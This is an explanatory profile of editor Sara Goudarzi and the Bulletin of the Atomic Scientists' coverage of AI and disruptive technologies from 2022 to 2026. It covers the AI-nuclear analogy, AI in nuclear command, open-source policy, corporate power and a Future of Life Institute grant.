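# Sara Goudarzi and the AI coverage of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

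## Goudarzi's job and the place of AI in the Bulletin

Sara Goudarzi is an associate editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and website about man-made threats to civilization. She runs its coverage of "disruptive technologies", the Bulletin's heading for artificial intelligence (AI), disinformation, surveillance and other new technologies that can cause large-scale harm. Most of that coverage is now about AI, a subject she shares with at least two other editors. The Bulletin is best known for the Doomsday Clock, a yearly estimate of how close humanity is to catastrophe, but Goudarzi does not set it.

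### The Bulletin and its Clock

Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin in Chicago in 1945, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It began as a mimeographed newsletter. The founders wanted scientists to help shape policy and the public to understand what the bomb meant. They also expected other dangerous inventions to follow. On its About page, the Bulletin still describes the bomb as "only the first of many dangerous presents" from modern science. Later editors could therefore cover new technologies as part of the original mission.

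The Doomsday Clock dates from 1947. Midnight stands for apocalypse, and the approach to it imitates the countdown to a nuclear explosion. According to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Science and Security Board, a panel of outside experts, sets the time each year in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the panel chose 85 seconds, the closest to midnight so far. John Mecklin, then the Bulletin's editor in chief, edited the statement but did not choose the time. The panel is also the magazine's editorial advisory board, according to the Asia Pacific Leadership Network's *The Bulletin Welcomes Top Nuclear Security Experts to Its Leadership*. In Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026), Mecklin called the Clock a metaphor and "not a scientific calculation", but defended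 it as the judgment of about 18 leading experts that reaches tens of millions of people.

Mecklin led the newsroom for nearly all of Goudarzi's known time there. Mecklin (2025) recalled that Kennette Benedict, then the executive director, appointed him in 2014. He had previously edited *High Country News*, a magazine about the American West, and worked as an investigative reporter in Houston, according to the Bulletin's *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) announced on social media that he was stepping down after 12 years, and Sharon Weinberger took over in August 2026. She had been national security editor at *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Hachette Book Group's *Sharon Weinberger*. Her latest book, the subject of Columbia Journalism Review's *I'm an optimist at heart*, is about Silicon Valley's growing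 hold on military technology.

The editor in chief has power over what the Bulletin publishes. The 2026 Mediabistro advertisement for the job listed managing the annual editorial budget as a duty and asked for experience directing editorial workflow. After consulting the chief executive and the staff, the editor in chief also picks the editorial fellows, who are outside experts writing regularly for a fixed term (Mecklin, 2026, *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow*). An article under Goudarzi's heading may therefore have begun with her, with Mecklin, or with a writer who sent in a proposal.

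### Goudarzi's post

Goudarzi came from science journalism. Her Bulletin staff biography, *Sara Goudarzi*, lists work in *Scientific American*, *The New York Times* and *National Geographic News*. She has also published a novel, *The Almond in the Apricot*, and several children's books.

Goudarzi has used two titles. Her biography, still current in September 2026, lists her as an associate editor. By December 2025 she was signing as disruptive technologies editor, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) used that title for her in its January 1 newsletter. Most likely, the first title gives her rank and the second her subject. In a close precedent, the Bulletin hired Jessica McKenzie in October 2021 as an associate editor in charge of all its climate coverage, as Ahmed (2021) reported in *McKenzie joins the Bulletin as associate editor*.

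Goudarzi's start date is less certain. Nothing public supports 2021, since her biography gives no date and her earliest known byline at the Bulletin is from December 2022. The Bulletin hired two other associate editors in 2021, McKenzie and, in February, Susan D'Agostino, a writer with a doctorate in mathematics who went on to interview AI researchers for the magazine. D'Agostino is the most plausible predecessor, but the Bulletin's *Susan D'Agostino joins the Bulletin* (2021) assigned her no particular subject, and no known announcement presents Goudarzi as her replacement. Late 2022 is the safest date for the start of Goudarzi's public work there, though she may have arrived somewhat earlier, since editors can work for months without a byline.

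### How AI gained its place

The Bulletin took up AI as one of several "disruptive technologies". Mecklin told Salon that the magazine formally adopted climate change as a subject in about 2007, together with biotechnology, which then mainly meant biological warfare. Editors later folded the biological subjects into the disruptive technologies category, which he described as a "grab bag" for any technology that could threaten civilization.

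In 2020 Mecklin put the coverage at about 40 percent nuclear and 40 percent climate. He described the remaining fifth or so, which included AI and pandemics, as a "threat multiplier" of the first two, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), which took the figures from E. Tammy Kim's profile of the magazine. On that view, a new technology mattered mostly because it could make nuclear war or climate damage more likely or worse. Kim's profile, also in Columbia Journalism Review, was itself largely about climate, and she suggested that no other publication covered climate in explicitly existential terms. In March 2022, Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin, of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, on climate change* (2022) still introduced the Bulletin as a nuclear magazine that had since given equal space to the climate.

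OpenAI released ChatGPT in autumn 2022. By June 2023 the Bulletin's homepage had tabs for nuclear risk, biosecurity, climate change, disruptive technologies and the Clock, and Columbia Journalism Review found that the articles under the disruptive technologies tab were largely about AI. AI filled so much of that category partly because biosecurity had moved out of it. Biosecurity already had its own heading in the Bulletin's mid-December newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In a newsletter looking back on 2023, Goudarzi wrote that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" in the magazine's digital pages (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

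The Bulletin gave AI more space, but there was still no agreement about the danger. Mecklin told Columbia Journalism Review in 2023 that the Clock's panel had discussed the automation of weapons and nuclear command systems, as well as the dispute among scientists over whether machine superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would ever arrive. Automation fits the "threat multiplier" description of 2020, whereas superintelligence would make AI a threat in its own right.

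The anniversary issue of December 2025 set out the new arrangement most formally. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) published it on December 10, 80 years to the day after the newsroom's founding. It was the first print issue since 2008, and according to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report* it looked at the future of the magazine's four main subjects. Biological threats were now a separate subject, alongside nuclear risk and climate change, and AI came under the fourth, the other disruptive technologies. The contents page of the Bulletin's *December 2025* (2025) leads with Mecklin's interview of Benedict. Mecklin (2025) also signed the introduction to the nuclear part, and Goudarzi signed the one for disruptive technologies. The Bulletin's About page still lists three areas, however, and its website still files biosecurity under disruptive technologies.

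Nuclear news drew the most readers. Richard Nephew's article on Iran's Fordow enrichment plant was the most read of 2025, with some 430,000 views after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June. Another article on the conflict, by Ed Lyman, drew 74,000. For comparison, the whole website has a little over 500,000 readers a month, though views and readers are different units and wartime traffic is exceptional. The annual report gives no comparable figure for any article on AI, so the size of Goudarzi's own audience is unknown.

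AI was not the theme of any other issue of the magazine in 2025 either. Those issues covered nuclear materials, environmental tipping points, pandemics, geopolitical flashpoints and the Trump administration's effect on the global order. The Bulletin's *November 2026* (2026) opens with climate science under Trump. AI was more prominent in events and awards that the Bulletin's leaders and judges controlled. The annual fundraising evening in November 2025 included a debate on AI as an existential risk, and that year's Leonard M. Rieser Award went to Ethan Beaty for an article on AI-generated misinformation during emergencies. This evidence suggests that AI's standing within the organization rose faster than any measurable demand for it among readers.

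### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Bomb-makers founded the Bulletin, so it was bound to face the question of whether AI is the next bomb. Rachel Bronson, the Bulletin's president and chief executive from 2015 to 2025 according to Salon's *Rachel Bronson*, co-wrote a May 2023 *Newsweek* article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". Mecklin pointed Columbia Journalism Review to the article as an example of the varied and sometimes conflicting views among the Bulletin's staff and contributors, not as the house position.

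The Bulletin later published a detailed case against relying on the comparison. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept one practical similarity, which is that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialized chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips. A government that controls the input can, in principle, control who builds the product.

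They argue that the likeness ends there, because nuclear controls rely on a fairly sharp line between civil and military use. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so the United States can supply nuclear fuel on condition that the recipient does neither. AI has no equivalent line, because the system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Nuclear controls also rely on visibility. Intelligence agencies can see when reactors, centrifuges and scientists cross borders, whereas anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. The builders differ too, since firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two.

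Klyman and Piliero go further and say that even companies with closed models can offer few assurances, because a little extra training on dangerous data removes the safeguards. This is the weaker part of the argument, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers still decides who may retrain it, and with what data, unless someone steals the model. The point is hard to rebut for openly released models.

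The authors therefore argue that where governments cannot contain a technology, they should try to agree on conduct instead. Their examples include the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and the Soviet-American Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricts what navies do near each other but does not limit their ships. They suggest that the agreement's rule on advance warning of dangerous maneuvers could be adapted into a rule on announcing large AI training runs. The one lesson they keep from the nuclear age is that rivals can share safety devices, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon.

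Other writers have objected to how the analogy affects people's thinking. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing reasoning that drove the arms race. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the framework raises false expectations and distracts from rules for particular sectors. These objections and Bronson's headline are partly about different things, since AI could be as dangerous as the bomb and still need quite different controls. Klyman and Piliero, who list catastrophic risk among the similarities, hold roughly that view.

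### Who edits what, and how anyone can tell

The overlap between AI and older dangers also shapes how the Bulletin divides its work. Each page of its website carries data that readers do not normally see, including a field for the editor's name. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports on Nobel laureates in Rome who warned that AI was eroding human control over nuclear decisions. Its listed editor is François Diaz-Maurin, and the Bulletin filed it under nuclear risk as well as AI. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) is an opinion piece on AI-designed viruses. Its listed editor is Matt Field, and it is filed under biosecurity alone, with AI only as a tag. These two articles suggest, but cannot establish, that AI stories go to whichever editor covers the harm AI might cause. That would leave Goudarzi with AI as a technology, an industry and a political force.

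It also means that nobody can credit her with an article merely because it is about AI. The public evidence connecting her to the coverage varies in strength. A byline proves that she wrote the piece. A signed introduction shows how she presented a group of articles and makes it likely that she was in charge of them, though someone else may have picked the contributors. A year-end list, in which a Bulletin editor recommends pieces from his or her own section, shows that she thought those pieces worth reading after they were published.

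Goudarzi's name in the editor field would show that the Bulletin's system credits her with handling the page, and even that needs caution. The editor listed for *AI for peace* is also one of its two authors. The page for Mecklin's call for new fellows lists Sarah Starkey as editor, and she drew the illustration. Starkey may have edited her editor in chief's text, or she may have only prepared the page for publication. None of the four alone proves that Goudarzi commissioned an article. Proving that would take a statement from her, the writer or a colleague who was there.

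## Writers and subjects of the AI coverage, 2022 to 2024

Goudarzi's year-end lists are the best public guide to what she valued in the coverage, because she chose the articles and gave her reasons under her own name. She published the earliest known list on December 29, 2022 (Goudarzi, 2022). Only one of its four picks was chiefly about AI, and she did not mention ChatGPT, which was a month old.

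### 2022: AI as one subject among several

Her first pick was an article on conspiracy thinking by Alan C. Miller, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist. She introduced it with the finding that about two-thirds of Republicans, and a third of all Americans, suspected fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Miller assessed how susceptible the public is to false information and what might correct it.

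Another pick dealt with surveillance after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights across the United States. It examined a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, on the digital traces that state governments and police could use against women seeking abortions. The Bulletin first ran the article before the Court's decision to overturn *Roe*.

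She also chose an analysis of how Russia, with China's help, spread the claim that the United States was to blame for the war in Ukraine. The campaign used social media influencers, spam services and partnerships with media organizations to target former Western colonies and other countries of the Global South. The article discussed whether such propaganda changes opinions or only brings out biases people already hold.

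In these three articles, the danger comes from governments and political movements, and technology makes their work easier. This is close to the "threat multiplier" view that Mecklin described in 2020, except that here the threat is political conflict.

The remaining pick was a three-part package on AI and art, in which artists and technical experts discussed image generators. Annie Dorsen, a theater artist who writes algorithms for her own shows, wrote the angriest of the known parts, *AI is plundering the imagination and replacing it with a slot machine*. Dorsen (2022) argued that artists learn from the trial and error of writing code. Typing prompts into GPT-3, DALL-E or Midjourney felt to her more like gambling, because she could not see why one word gave a different result from another and could only try again.

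Dorsen accepted the common complaints that AI companies use artists' work without credit or payment and consume a lot of energy. But she expected professional artists to lose interest in a tool that made the important decisions for them. She worried more about hobbyists and children, whose curiosity she thought the companies would capture before it had developed. She borrowed the term "symbolic misery" from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who used it for the disaffection of people whose experience comes packaged by large businesses. Dorsen based the essay on her own trials with the software and offered no evidence about hobbyists or children. The section had already published her complaint about corporate power when ChatGPT appeared.

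### 2023: from misuse to control

A year later AI dominated Goudarzi's list. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced the list in its newsletter of January 1, 2024, with her remark about AI's "generous amount of real estate". The announcement named none of her picks, but it said she saw the job as breaking through the noise, explaining how the applications work and examining both risks and possibilities. Some of the year's AI coverage fell under Matt Field's separate list of biosecurity articles in the same newsletter, whose subjects included AI's potential to help bioterrorists.

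The subjects changed along with the volume of coverage. Most of the 2022 picks were about what people might do with a technology, whereas many of the 2023 articles were about how governments should control AI itself. In June the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) ran an article expressing doubt that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was the best model for an AI regulator. The debate also became more specific, judging by the titles on the Bulletin's page for *large language models*. Matthew E. Walsh argued that AI for biological design needs different rules from chatbots, and Thomas Gaulkin, a Bulletin editor, reported on weapons experts who tried to make GPT-4 "do bad things".

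The most alarmed writers of the summer were Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark (2023), all of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. They opposed building AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Their article appeared in July, a day before the United Nations Security Council was to discuss AI.

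The article was also a kind of advertisement, since it opened with the Future of Life Institute's own short film, *Artificial Escalation*. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China have adopted such systems to give their commanders better intelligence and more time. By the institute's account, everything speeds up instead, and American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders have little time to work out what is happening.

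The authors gave several reasons to expect this outside fiction. Two systems that had each passed their tests could still drive each other to extremes, as rival trading algorithms did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash." Developers would have to train the systems on synthetic data, without knowing the full extent of an adversary's capabilities. Linking all the sensors into one network would let a single failure or intrusion spread. AI-generated misinformation could obscure the facts just as automation was replacing the personal contacts through which adversaries have traditionally reassured each other. Officers under stress would tend to accept the machine's advice, because rejecting it requires some understanding of how the machine reached it, which even the designers lack.

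The article's case depends on its argument about deference. Governments usually answer such fears by promising to keep a human in the loop. The flash-crash comparison is weak if that human really decides, because trading algorithms act without approval, but it holds if approval becomes a formality. Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark thought it would become one. They thought people would most realistically lose control of AI by handing it over willingly, "under the illusion that they still have it". They cited no studies of how officers treat automated advice, so their prediction remains a plausible guess. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists filed the article under both AI and nuclear risk, so it is unclear whether Goudarzi or a nuclear editor handled it.

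### The September 2023 issue

The Bulletin devoted its September 2023 magazine to "the hype, peril, and promise" of AI. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the *Introduction* on Mecklin's behalf, as the Bulletin told newsletter readers (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023), though a library record lists him as the author (Mecklin, 2023). The issue was about whether anyone can manage AI so that its benefits far outweigh its harms, and the contributors' worries differed.

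Two professors, Moran Cerf and Adam Waytz, argued in *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans* that people cause the same harms as AI on a larger scale, and that attention to AI had distracted from this. They accepted that AI's risks, including misinformation, biased algorithms, security breaches and possibly existential threats, were real and important. But they wanted critics to judge these dangers against those that humans pose, and suggested that AI could help people make decisions.

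Two months earlier, Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark had argued almost the reverse, predicting that AI advice would weaken human judgment. The comparison Cerf and Waytz proposed works well when a person and a machine do the same task separately and someone can count the errors of each. It is less useful for nuclear command, where the feared error comes from people and machines working together.

For the issue, Mecklin interviewed Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology. They discussed the struggle for world leadership in AI, chiefly between the United States and China, according to the newsletter promoting the issue (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). The newsletter also featured two nuclear experts who saw possible advantages in using AI to produce nuclear material, provided that the work was done responsibly. That position is compatible with keeping AI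 out of nuclear command, since a production plant does not have to act on its software's advice within minutes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) featured Goudarzi's article for the issue, on the hype around chatbots, in mid-September.

In October, Susan D'Agostino, by then described as a science writer, interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist often called a "godfather" of AI. Bengio wanted a "humanity defense organization", and the two discussed taboos among researchers and why leading experts disagree about the danger, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). Within about four months, readers had seen a campaign against AI in nuclear command, a plea to worry more about people, and Bengio's call for a new institution to defend humanity, so the Bulletin's choice of writers that year does not show a single position on AI risk.

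### 2024: rules and elections

Military AI and regulation remained a large part of the coverage. In January 2024 Steven Feldstein urged countries to agree on common rules for new military technology before it was too late, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' (2024) summary of his article. Owen J. Daniels and Andrew Imbrie were concerned that governments might misread each other's intentions over AI. They proposed "costly signaling", a term from international relations for statements or actions that others believe because the sender would lose too much by bluffing. Klyman and Piliero's proposal for agreements on conduct belongs in the same group.

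Aguirre wanted binding law instead. In September he wrote an article urging California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign a bill regulating AI models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) put the article at the top of its September 30 newsletter, the day after Newsom vetoed the bill.

By then the magazine had turned to the US presidential election. Mecklin and Dan Drollette Jr., another Bulletin editor, introduced a September issue on elections, democracy and the spread of information (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). For that issue Gaulkin interviewed Jibran Ilyas, a campaign volunteer living in the United States who had used AI to intervene in Pakistan's elections. In the headline, the magazine credited Ilyas with helping to "swing" the result. But he was describing his own project, so the interview is weak evidence of how many votes it changed.

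In October, Abi Olvera argued in *Don't panic: AI can strengthen democracy too* that AI's effect on political debate and tolerance would probably be subtler than people had first feared (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). She added that AI could even improve public input and collaboration if used wisely.

Olvera's article opens in Colombia in the 1940s, where a neighbor woke Carlos Restrepo at night and told him to flee because people in his town wanted to kill him for his politics. A winner-take-all system had sharpened the rivalry between Liberals and Conservatives until whole areas belonged to one side. The example suggests that the deadliest kind of polarization doesn't need AI. Goudarzi's 2022 list unintentionally supports this to some extent, since the widespread suspicion of fraud in 2020 came two years before ChatGPT. Neither example rules out AI making such divisions worse.

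Ali Nouri, a former Biden administration official, wrote in *On November 5, AI is also on the ballot* about how the election would help decide AI policy, rather than how AI would affect the election. This soon became the main subject on the Bulletin's *artificial intelligence* page, where an article by Goudarzi on Donald Trump's potential impact on technology appears shortly after the vote, followed by a series of memos to Trump.

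There is no known list by Goudarzi of the best technology articles of 2024. A "best of 2024" newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) lists her as one of five editors behind an interactive timeline comparing how the Trump and Biden administrations had handled nuclear risk, climate change, biosecurity and disruptive technologies. Drollette's list of the year's best magazine articles, reposted in *Wrap-up of 2024*, included subjects ranging from melting glaciers and breadfruit trees to "the Greta Thunberg of AI". Because the timeline was joint work and Drollette's list drew on the whole magazine, Goudarzi's own preferences are harder to establish for 2024 than for 2022.

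### The editorial fellows

Olvera, an editorial fellow, followed her article on democracy with *Why nobody can see inside AI's black box*. Its title concerns the same gap in understanding that Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark had given as a reason to keep AI out of nuclear command.

Trenton W. Ford, a data scientist, also held a fellowship. The Bulletin published his articles under artificial intelligence and under disruptive technologies.

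Fellowships also covered subjects other than AI. Kimberly Ma, a fellow in 2023, wrote about low pay, burnout and harassment in public health jobs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) nevertheless labeled her article "disruptive technologies", which suggests that the heading still covered subjects far from Goudarzi's.

A fellow who writes repeatedly can shape a section more than a one-time contributor. The editor in chief appoints fellows in consultation with the staff, so Goudarzi may have advised on Ford and Olvera, but she did not make the decision. In August 2026 Mecklin invited applications in two areas, biosecurity and "disruptive technology/AI". The Bulletin planned to announce the new fellows in September, after Weinberger had taken over, so she probably made the final choice. The call's wording also puts AI on the same level as disruptive technology as a whole, which fits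 the direction the coverage had taken since 2022.

### Who wrote about AI

The 17 outside contributors with an identifiable Bulletin article on AI from these years give a rough picture of the writers. The count excludes staff, interviewees and Miller, who wrote about conspiracy thinking.

| Main occupation | Number | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research, advocacy or government | 7 | Daniels, Feldstein, Javorsky, Klyman, Nouri, Olvera, Walsh |
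| Academic | 6 | Aguirre, Cerf, Ford, Imbrie, Tegmark, Waytz |
| Artist | 2 | Dorsen, Katie Peyton Hofstadter |
| Journalist | 1 | D'Agostino |
| AI company staff | 0 | |
| Unclear | 1 | Piliero |

Some writers fit more than one group. Aguirre and Tegmark are physics professors, but they wrote about nuclear command with a colleague from the institute they help to lead. Counting them under policy or advocacy instead would leave four academics and bring that group to nine. Journalists would make up a larger share if the count included the Bulletin's own staff, since Goudarzi, Mecklin and Gaulkin all wrote about AI or interviewed people about it. The sample favors articles that the Bulletin promoted in newsletters or kept prominent on its website.

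Even so, none of the writers is known to work for an AI company, which is striking because companies build nearly all the leading models. The Bulletin may have preferred independent writers, or employees may have been unwilling or unable to write for it. Three of the 17 came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization that had a larger presence than any company.

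## Coverage of technology companies' power since late 2024

Before the 2024 election, most of the Bulletin's writers on AI wrote about what the systems might do, such as speed up a nuclear crisis or mislead voters. Afterwards, more of them wrote about who controls the systems, especially the companies that build them and those companies' ties to Donald Trump's administration. Dorsen had already complained about corporate power in 2022, but by the end of 2025 Goudarzi was presenting the whole year's work under that theme.

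### The 2024 election

Goudarzi's article *Trump's potential impact on emerging and disruptive technologies* appeared in the newsletter of November 7, 2024, two days after the presidential election. She gathered experts' views on how the incoming administration would affect AI, drones and online misinformation (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The article collects other people's forecasts, so it is better evidence of what she thought worth asking than of her own opinions. Her subject was still mainly government policy, but the Bulletin illustrated the newsletter with a photograph of Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, at a Trump rally. Trump had suggested that Musk could lead a commission on government efficiency.

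In the same newsletter, Steven Feldstein's *Is the reign of tech titans coming to an end?* considered whether technology magnates were more powerful than ever, with states subservient to their whims, or whether people exaggerated their influence. Musk's case fits both possibilities, since he was about to gain unusual access to the state, but only because an elected president had offered it.

### Advice to the new president

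Around Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Bulletin ran a series of articles written as memos to him. At least three were about AI, and it filed those under disruptive technologies. Goudarzi may well have handled them, but there is no public evidence that she did.

Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist, urged Trump to make sensible AI policies "that focus on real—not speculative—concerns". An official who took the advice would still have to decide which concerns were speculative, which can be hard. Johnathan Falcone, for example, used his memo to ask for specific guidelines on AI in nuclear command and control, the subject that had alarmed Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark in 2023. The danger is speculative in the sense that no AI system has started a nuclear war, but a government that waited for proof would be too late to prevent one.

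Ozan Ahmet Cetin, of the Washington office of the Turkish think tank SETA, made the argument closest to the section's new theme. In *Memo to Trump*, Cetin (2025) asked the administration to stay friendly to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may use and modify for free. Their developers also release the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so others can adapt the models without repeating the expensive training.

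Opponents of open release usually fear that criminals or terrorists will misuse the models and that rivals such as China will catch up. Cetin thought both fears were exaggerated. On misuse, he replied that a community of experts constantly examines open models, finds their weaknesses and offers fixes. On China, he argued that AI changes too fast for secrecy to protect a lead for long. He thought the competition that matters is over whose standards, infrastructure and ethical frameworks the rest of the world adopts, and that a country gives up that influence if it closes off its models. He added that open models spread the economic value of AI to startups and individual developers instead of leaving it with a few owners.

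His answer on misuse is the weakest of these. A fix does not reach the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants a dangerous model can decline the fix. A few months earlier, Klyman and Piliero had warned that a little retraining strips out a model's safeguards. The argument about ownership is stronger, although free models do not give a startup the chips and data centers it needs to run them on a large scale.

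Cetin also quoted Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that releasing a model does not give away a massive advantage over the next best ones. Zuckerberg was not neutral, since Meta was then the best-known American company giving its models away. Cetin's policy was meant to spread control of the technology, but some of his recommendations would also have helped large companies. Besides federal grants for open-source work and a consortium with allied countries on AI standards, he proposed tax credits for private contributors and a corporate council on open AI. The last two could have given the technology's biggest owners public money and a formal voice in government.

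Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist who studies migration, wrote about the people the technology is used on. *The walls have eyes*, which the Bulletin ran shortly before the memos, covered Trump's plans to "supercharge border security with tech". In a parallel article for Just Security, an online law and policy forum, she argued that algorithms can discriminate by race and that surveillance can push migrants into deadly terrain such as the Sonoran Desert. Border officials already make decisions with broad discretion and little transparency, and the people affected have almost no power to challenge those decisions.

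Molnar also pointed out that much of this technology predated Trump and that Democrats had expanded the border industry. Her evidence included a photograph she took in Arizona in May 2024, when Biden was president, of a surveillance tower made by the defense company Elbit Systems. The change of president therefore cannot explain all of the contractors' influence.

### Goudarzi's list for 2025

The Bulletin announced Goudarzi's next known year-end list on January 1, 2026, under the title *How Big Tech redefined governance and the economy in 2025*. It appeared below a photograph of Trump laughing with Zuckerberg at a White House dinner for business and technology leaders. The Bulletin described the selection as articles on the AI revolution and "the expanding influence of powerful technology companies", but named none of the articles. The announcement is therefore good evidence of the theme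 Goudarzi chose, but it doesn't show which writers she preferred.

The Bulletin's annual report for 2025 has a passage on disruptive technologies with almost the same title and some of the same wording, so one probably drew on the other. The Bulletin gave more detail there. Its main example was Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that gained access to government databases holding millions of people's personal information. It also mentioned AI-assisted surveillance and the spread of Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" habits into government. Feldstein had left open whether the magnates' power was real or exaggerated. A year later, the Bulletin called their influence on government "abundantly clear", but added that elected leaders and citizens could still develop rules to protect democratic values.

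DOGE only partly supports that claim. Musk's team worked inside the executive branch on the president's authority, so it is more an example of a businessman using state power than of a company replacing the state. Still, the case differs sharply from Goudarzi's 2022 pick on abortion surveillance. The danger in both was an official search through personal records, but in 2025 a technology executive led the searchers.

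Goudarzi's attention had shifted only partly to the companies. In her signed introduction to the disruptive technologies part of the December 2025 anniversary issue, she named misinformation and AI themselves as the two forces reshaping society. In the same issue, Trenton W. Ford, by then a former editorial fellow, traced social division to the way algorithms classify people. He called the problem "structural" and located it in the algorithms, what they measure and the questions people ask, which implies that replacing a few powerful owners would not be enough to solve it.

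### The AI Power Trip

The Bulletin made the theme a formal project on October 6, 2025, when it announced a year-long series, The AI Power Trip. The series would examine how the people and organizations developing AI "are gaining control" of government, information, energy resources, the military-industrial complex and more, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The Future of Life Institute funded the series, according to the same announcement.

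The article directly below it, apparently the first, was by the science and technology journalist Jeremy Hsu. He wrote about the Trump administration's new $100,000 fee for applications under the H-1B program, which lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers. The administration also planned to favor better-paid applicants in the selection. Experts in the article warned that together these changes could weaken the United States' lead in AI by cutting off foreign talent, according to CSET's *How Trump's new H-1B fee will hurt Silicon Valley and AI startups* (2025). Hsu interviewed an analyst from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

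This was an odd opening for a series on companies gaining control, because the government was using its power over the industry and the companies stood to lose. The article fits the series better if the losses are uneven. A $100,000 fee is a much greater burden for a startup than for a trillion-dollar company, and so is a preference for high salaries. The policy could therefore hurt the industry overall while strengthening its largest companies.

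A video by Erik English, one of the Bulletin's multimedia editors, accompanied the launch. In it, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described AI as the latest of many tools for predicting how people will behave. Some people believe such predictions can improve lives, while others may exploit them for financial gain.

The best evidence of Goudarzi's own part in the series is the page data for a June 2026 article, *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026). The data place the article in The AI Power Trip and list Goudarzi as editor, so she very probably handled it. There is no comparable record for Hsu's article. Sherman discussed two models made by the American company Anthropic and argued that controls on exporting software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.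 His argument extends Klyman and Piliero's contrast between scarce chips and easily copied models.

The Bulletin also covered the companies' power in articles it did not label as part of the series. In December 2025, Hsu argued in *When It All Comes Crashing Down* (2025) that investors had made a trillion-dollar bet on generative AI and that the marketing had run ahead of the technology's present value. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he foresaw "growing societal costs that everyone will pay for" whenever the bubble burst, including the burden on energy supplies. If he is right, the companies' failure could also impose costs on the public.

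In August 2026, *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026) mapped links between the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which oversee the military, and more than 100 defense contractors, consultants and lobbyists. The subject closely fits the series' stated scope, but the Bulletin did not file the article under the series, and the listed editor is Thomas Gaulkin. Corporate power had become a concern of the whole newsroom, including Mecklin, its editor in chief, so the coverage was not Goudarzi's work alone.

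The Bulletin also continued to cover what AI systems themselves do. An article in January 2026 discussed the AI Incident Database, in which researchers have collected reports of harm since 2018. By December 2024 it had 861 entries, half of them from 2022 onward, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The rise may partly reflect wider use of AI and closer press attention.

### The grant

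The Future of Life Institute's grant page *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, dated July 8, 2025, gives a recommended amount of $315,975 for articles on how AI developers "gain influence and power in politics, information control, and military systems". The page lists Barb Vicory as primary investigator and does not mention Goudarzi or Mecklin.

The grant is large for an organization of the Bulletin's size, equal to about 9 percent of the $3.5 million in revenue it reported for the year ending June 30, 2025. Foundation grants supplied 19 percent of that revenue, or roughly $665,000, so this grant equals nearly half of a year's foundation income. Without donated goods and services, which made up 23 percent of revenue, the grant's share rises to about 12 percent. These are comparisons of size only, because the institute posted the page eight days after the financial year closed and the money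 may belong to a later year or to more than one.

The two organizations had other ties. Three of the institute's staff and leaders had written for the Bulletin in 2023, and the Bulletin lists the institute among the groups that helped publicize the Doomsday Clock. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors and took part in the AI debate at the Bulletin's November 2025 fundraising evening.

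### Whether the funder steered the coverage

A reader could reasonably worry that a magazine funded by a campaigning organization would favor its cause, or avoid criticizing it, in the hope of another grant, even if nobody at the institute asked for this.

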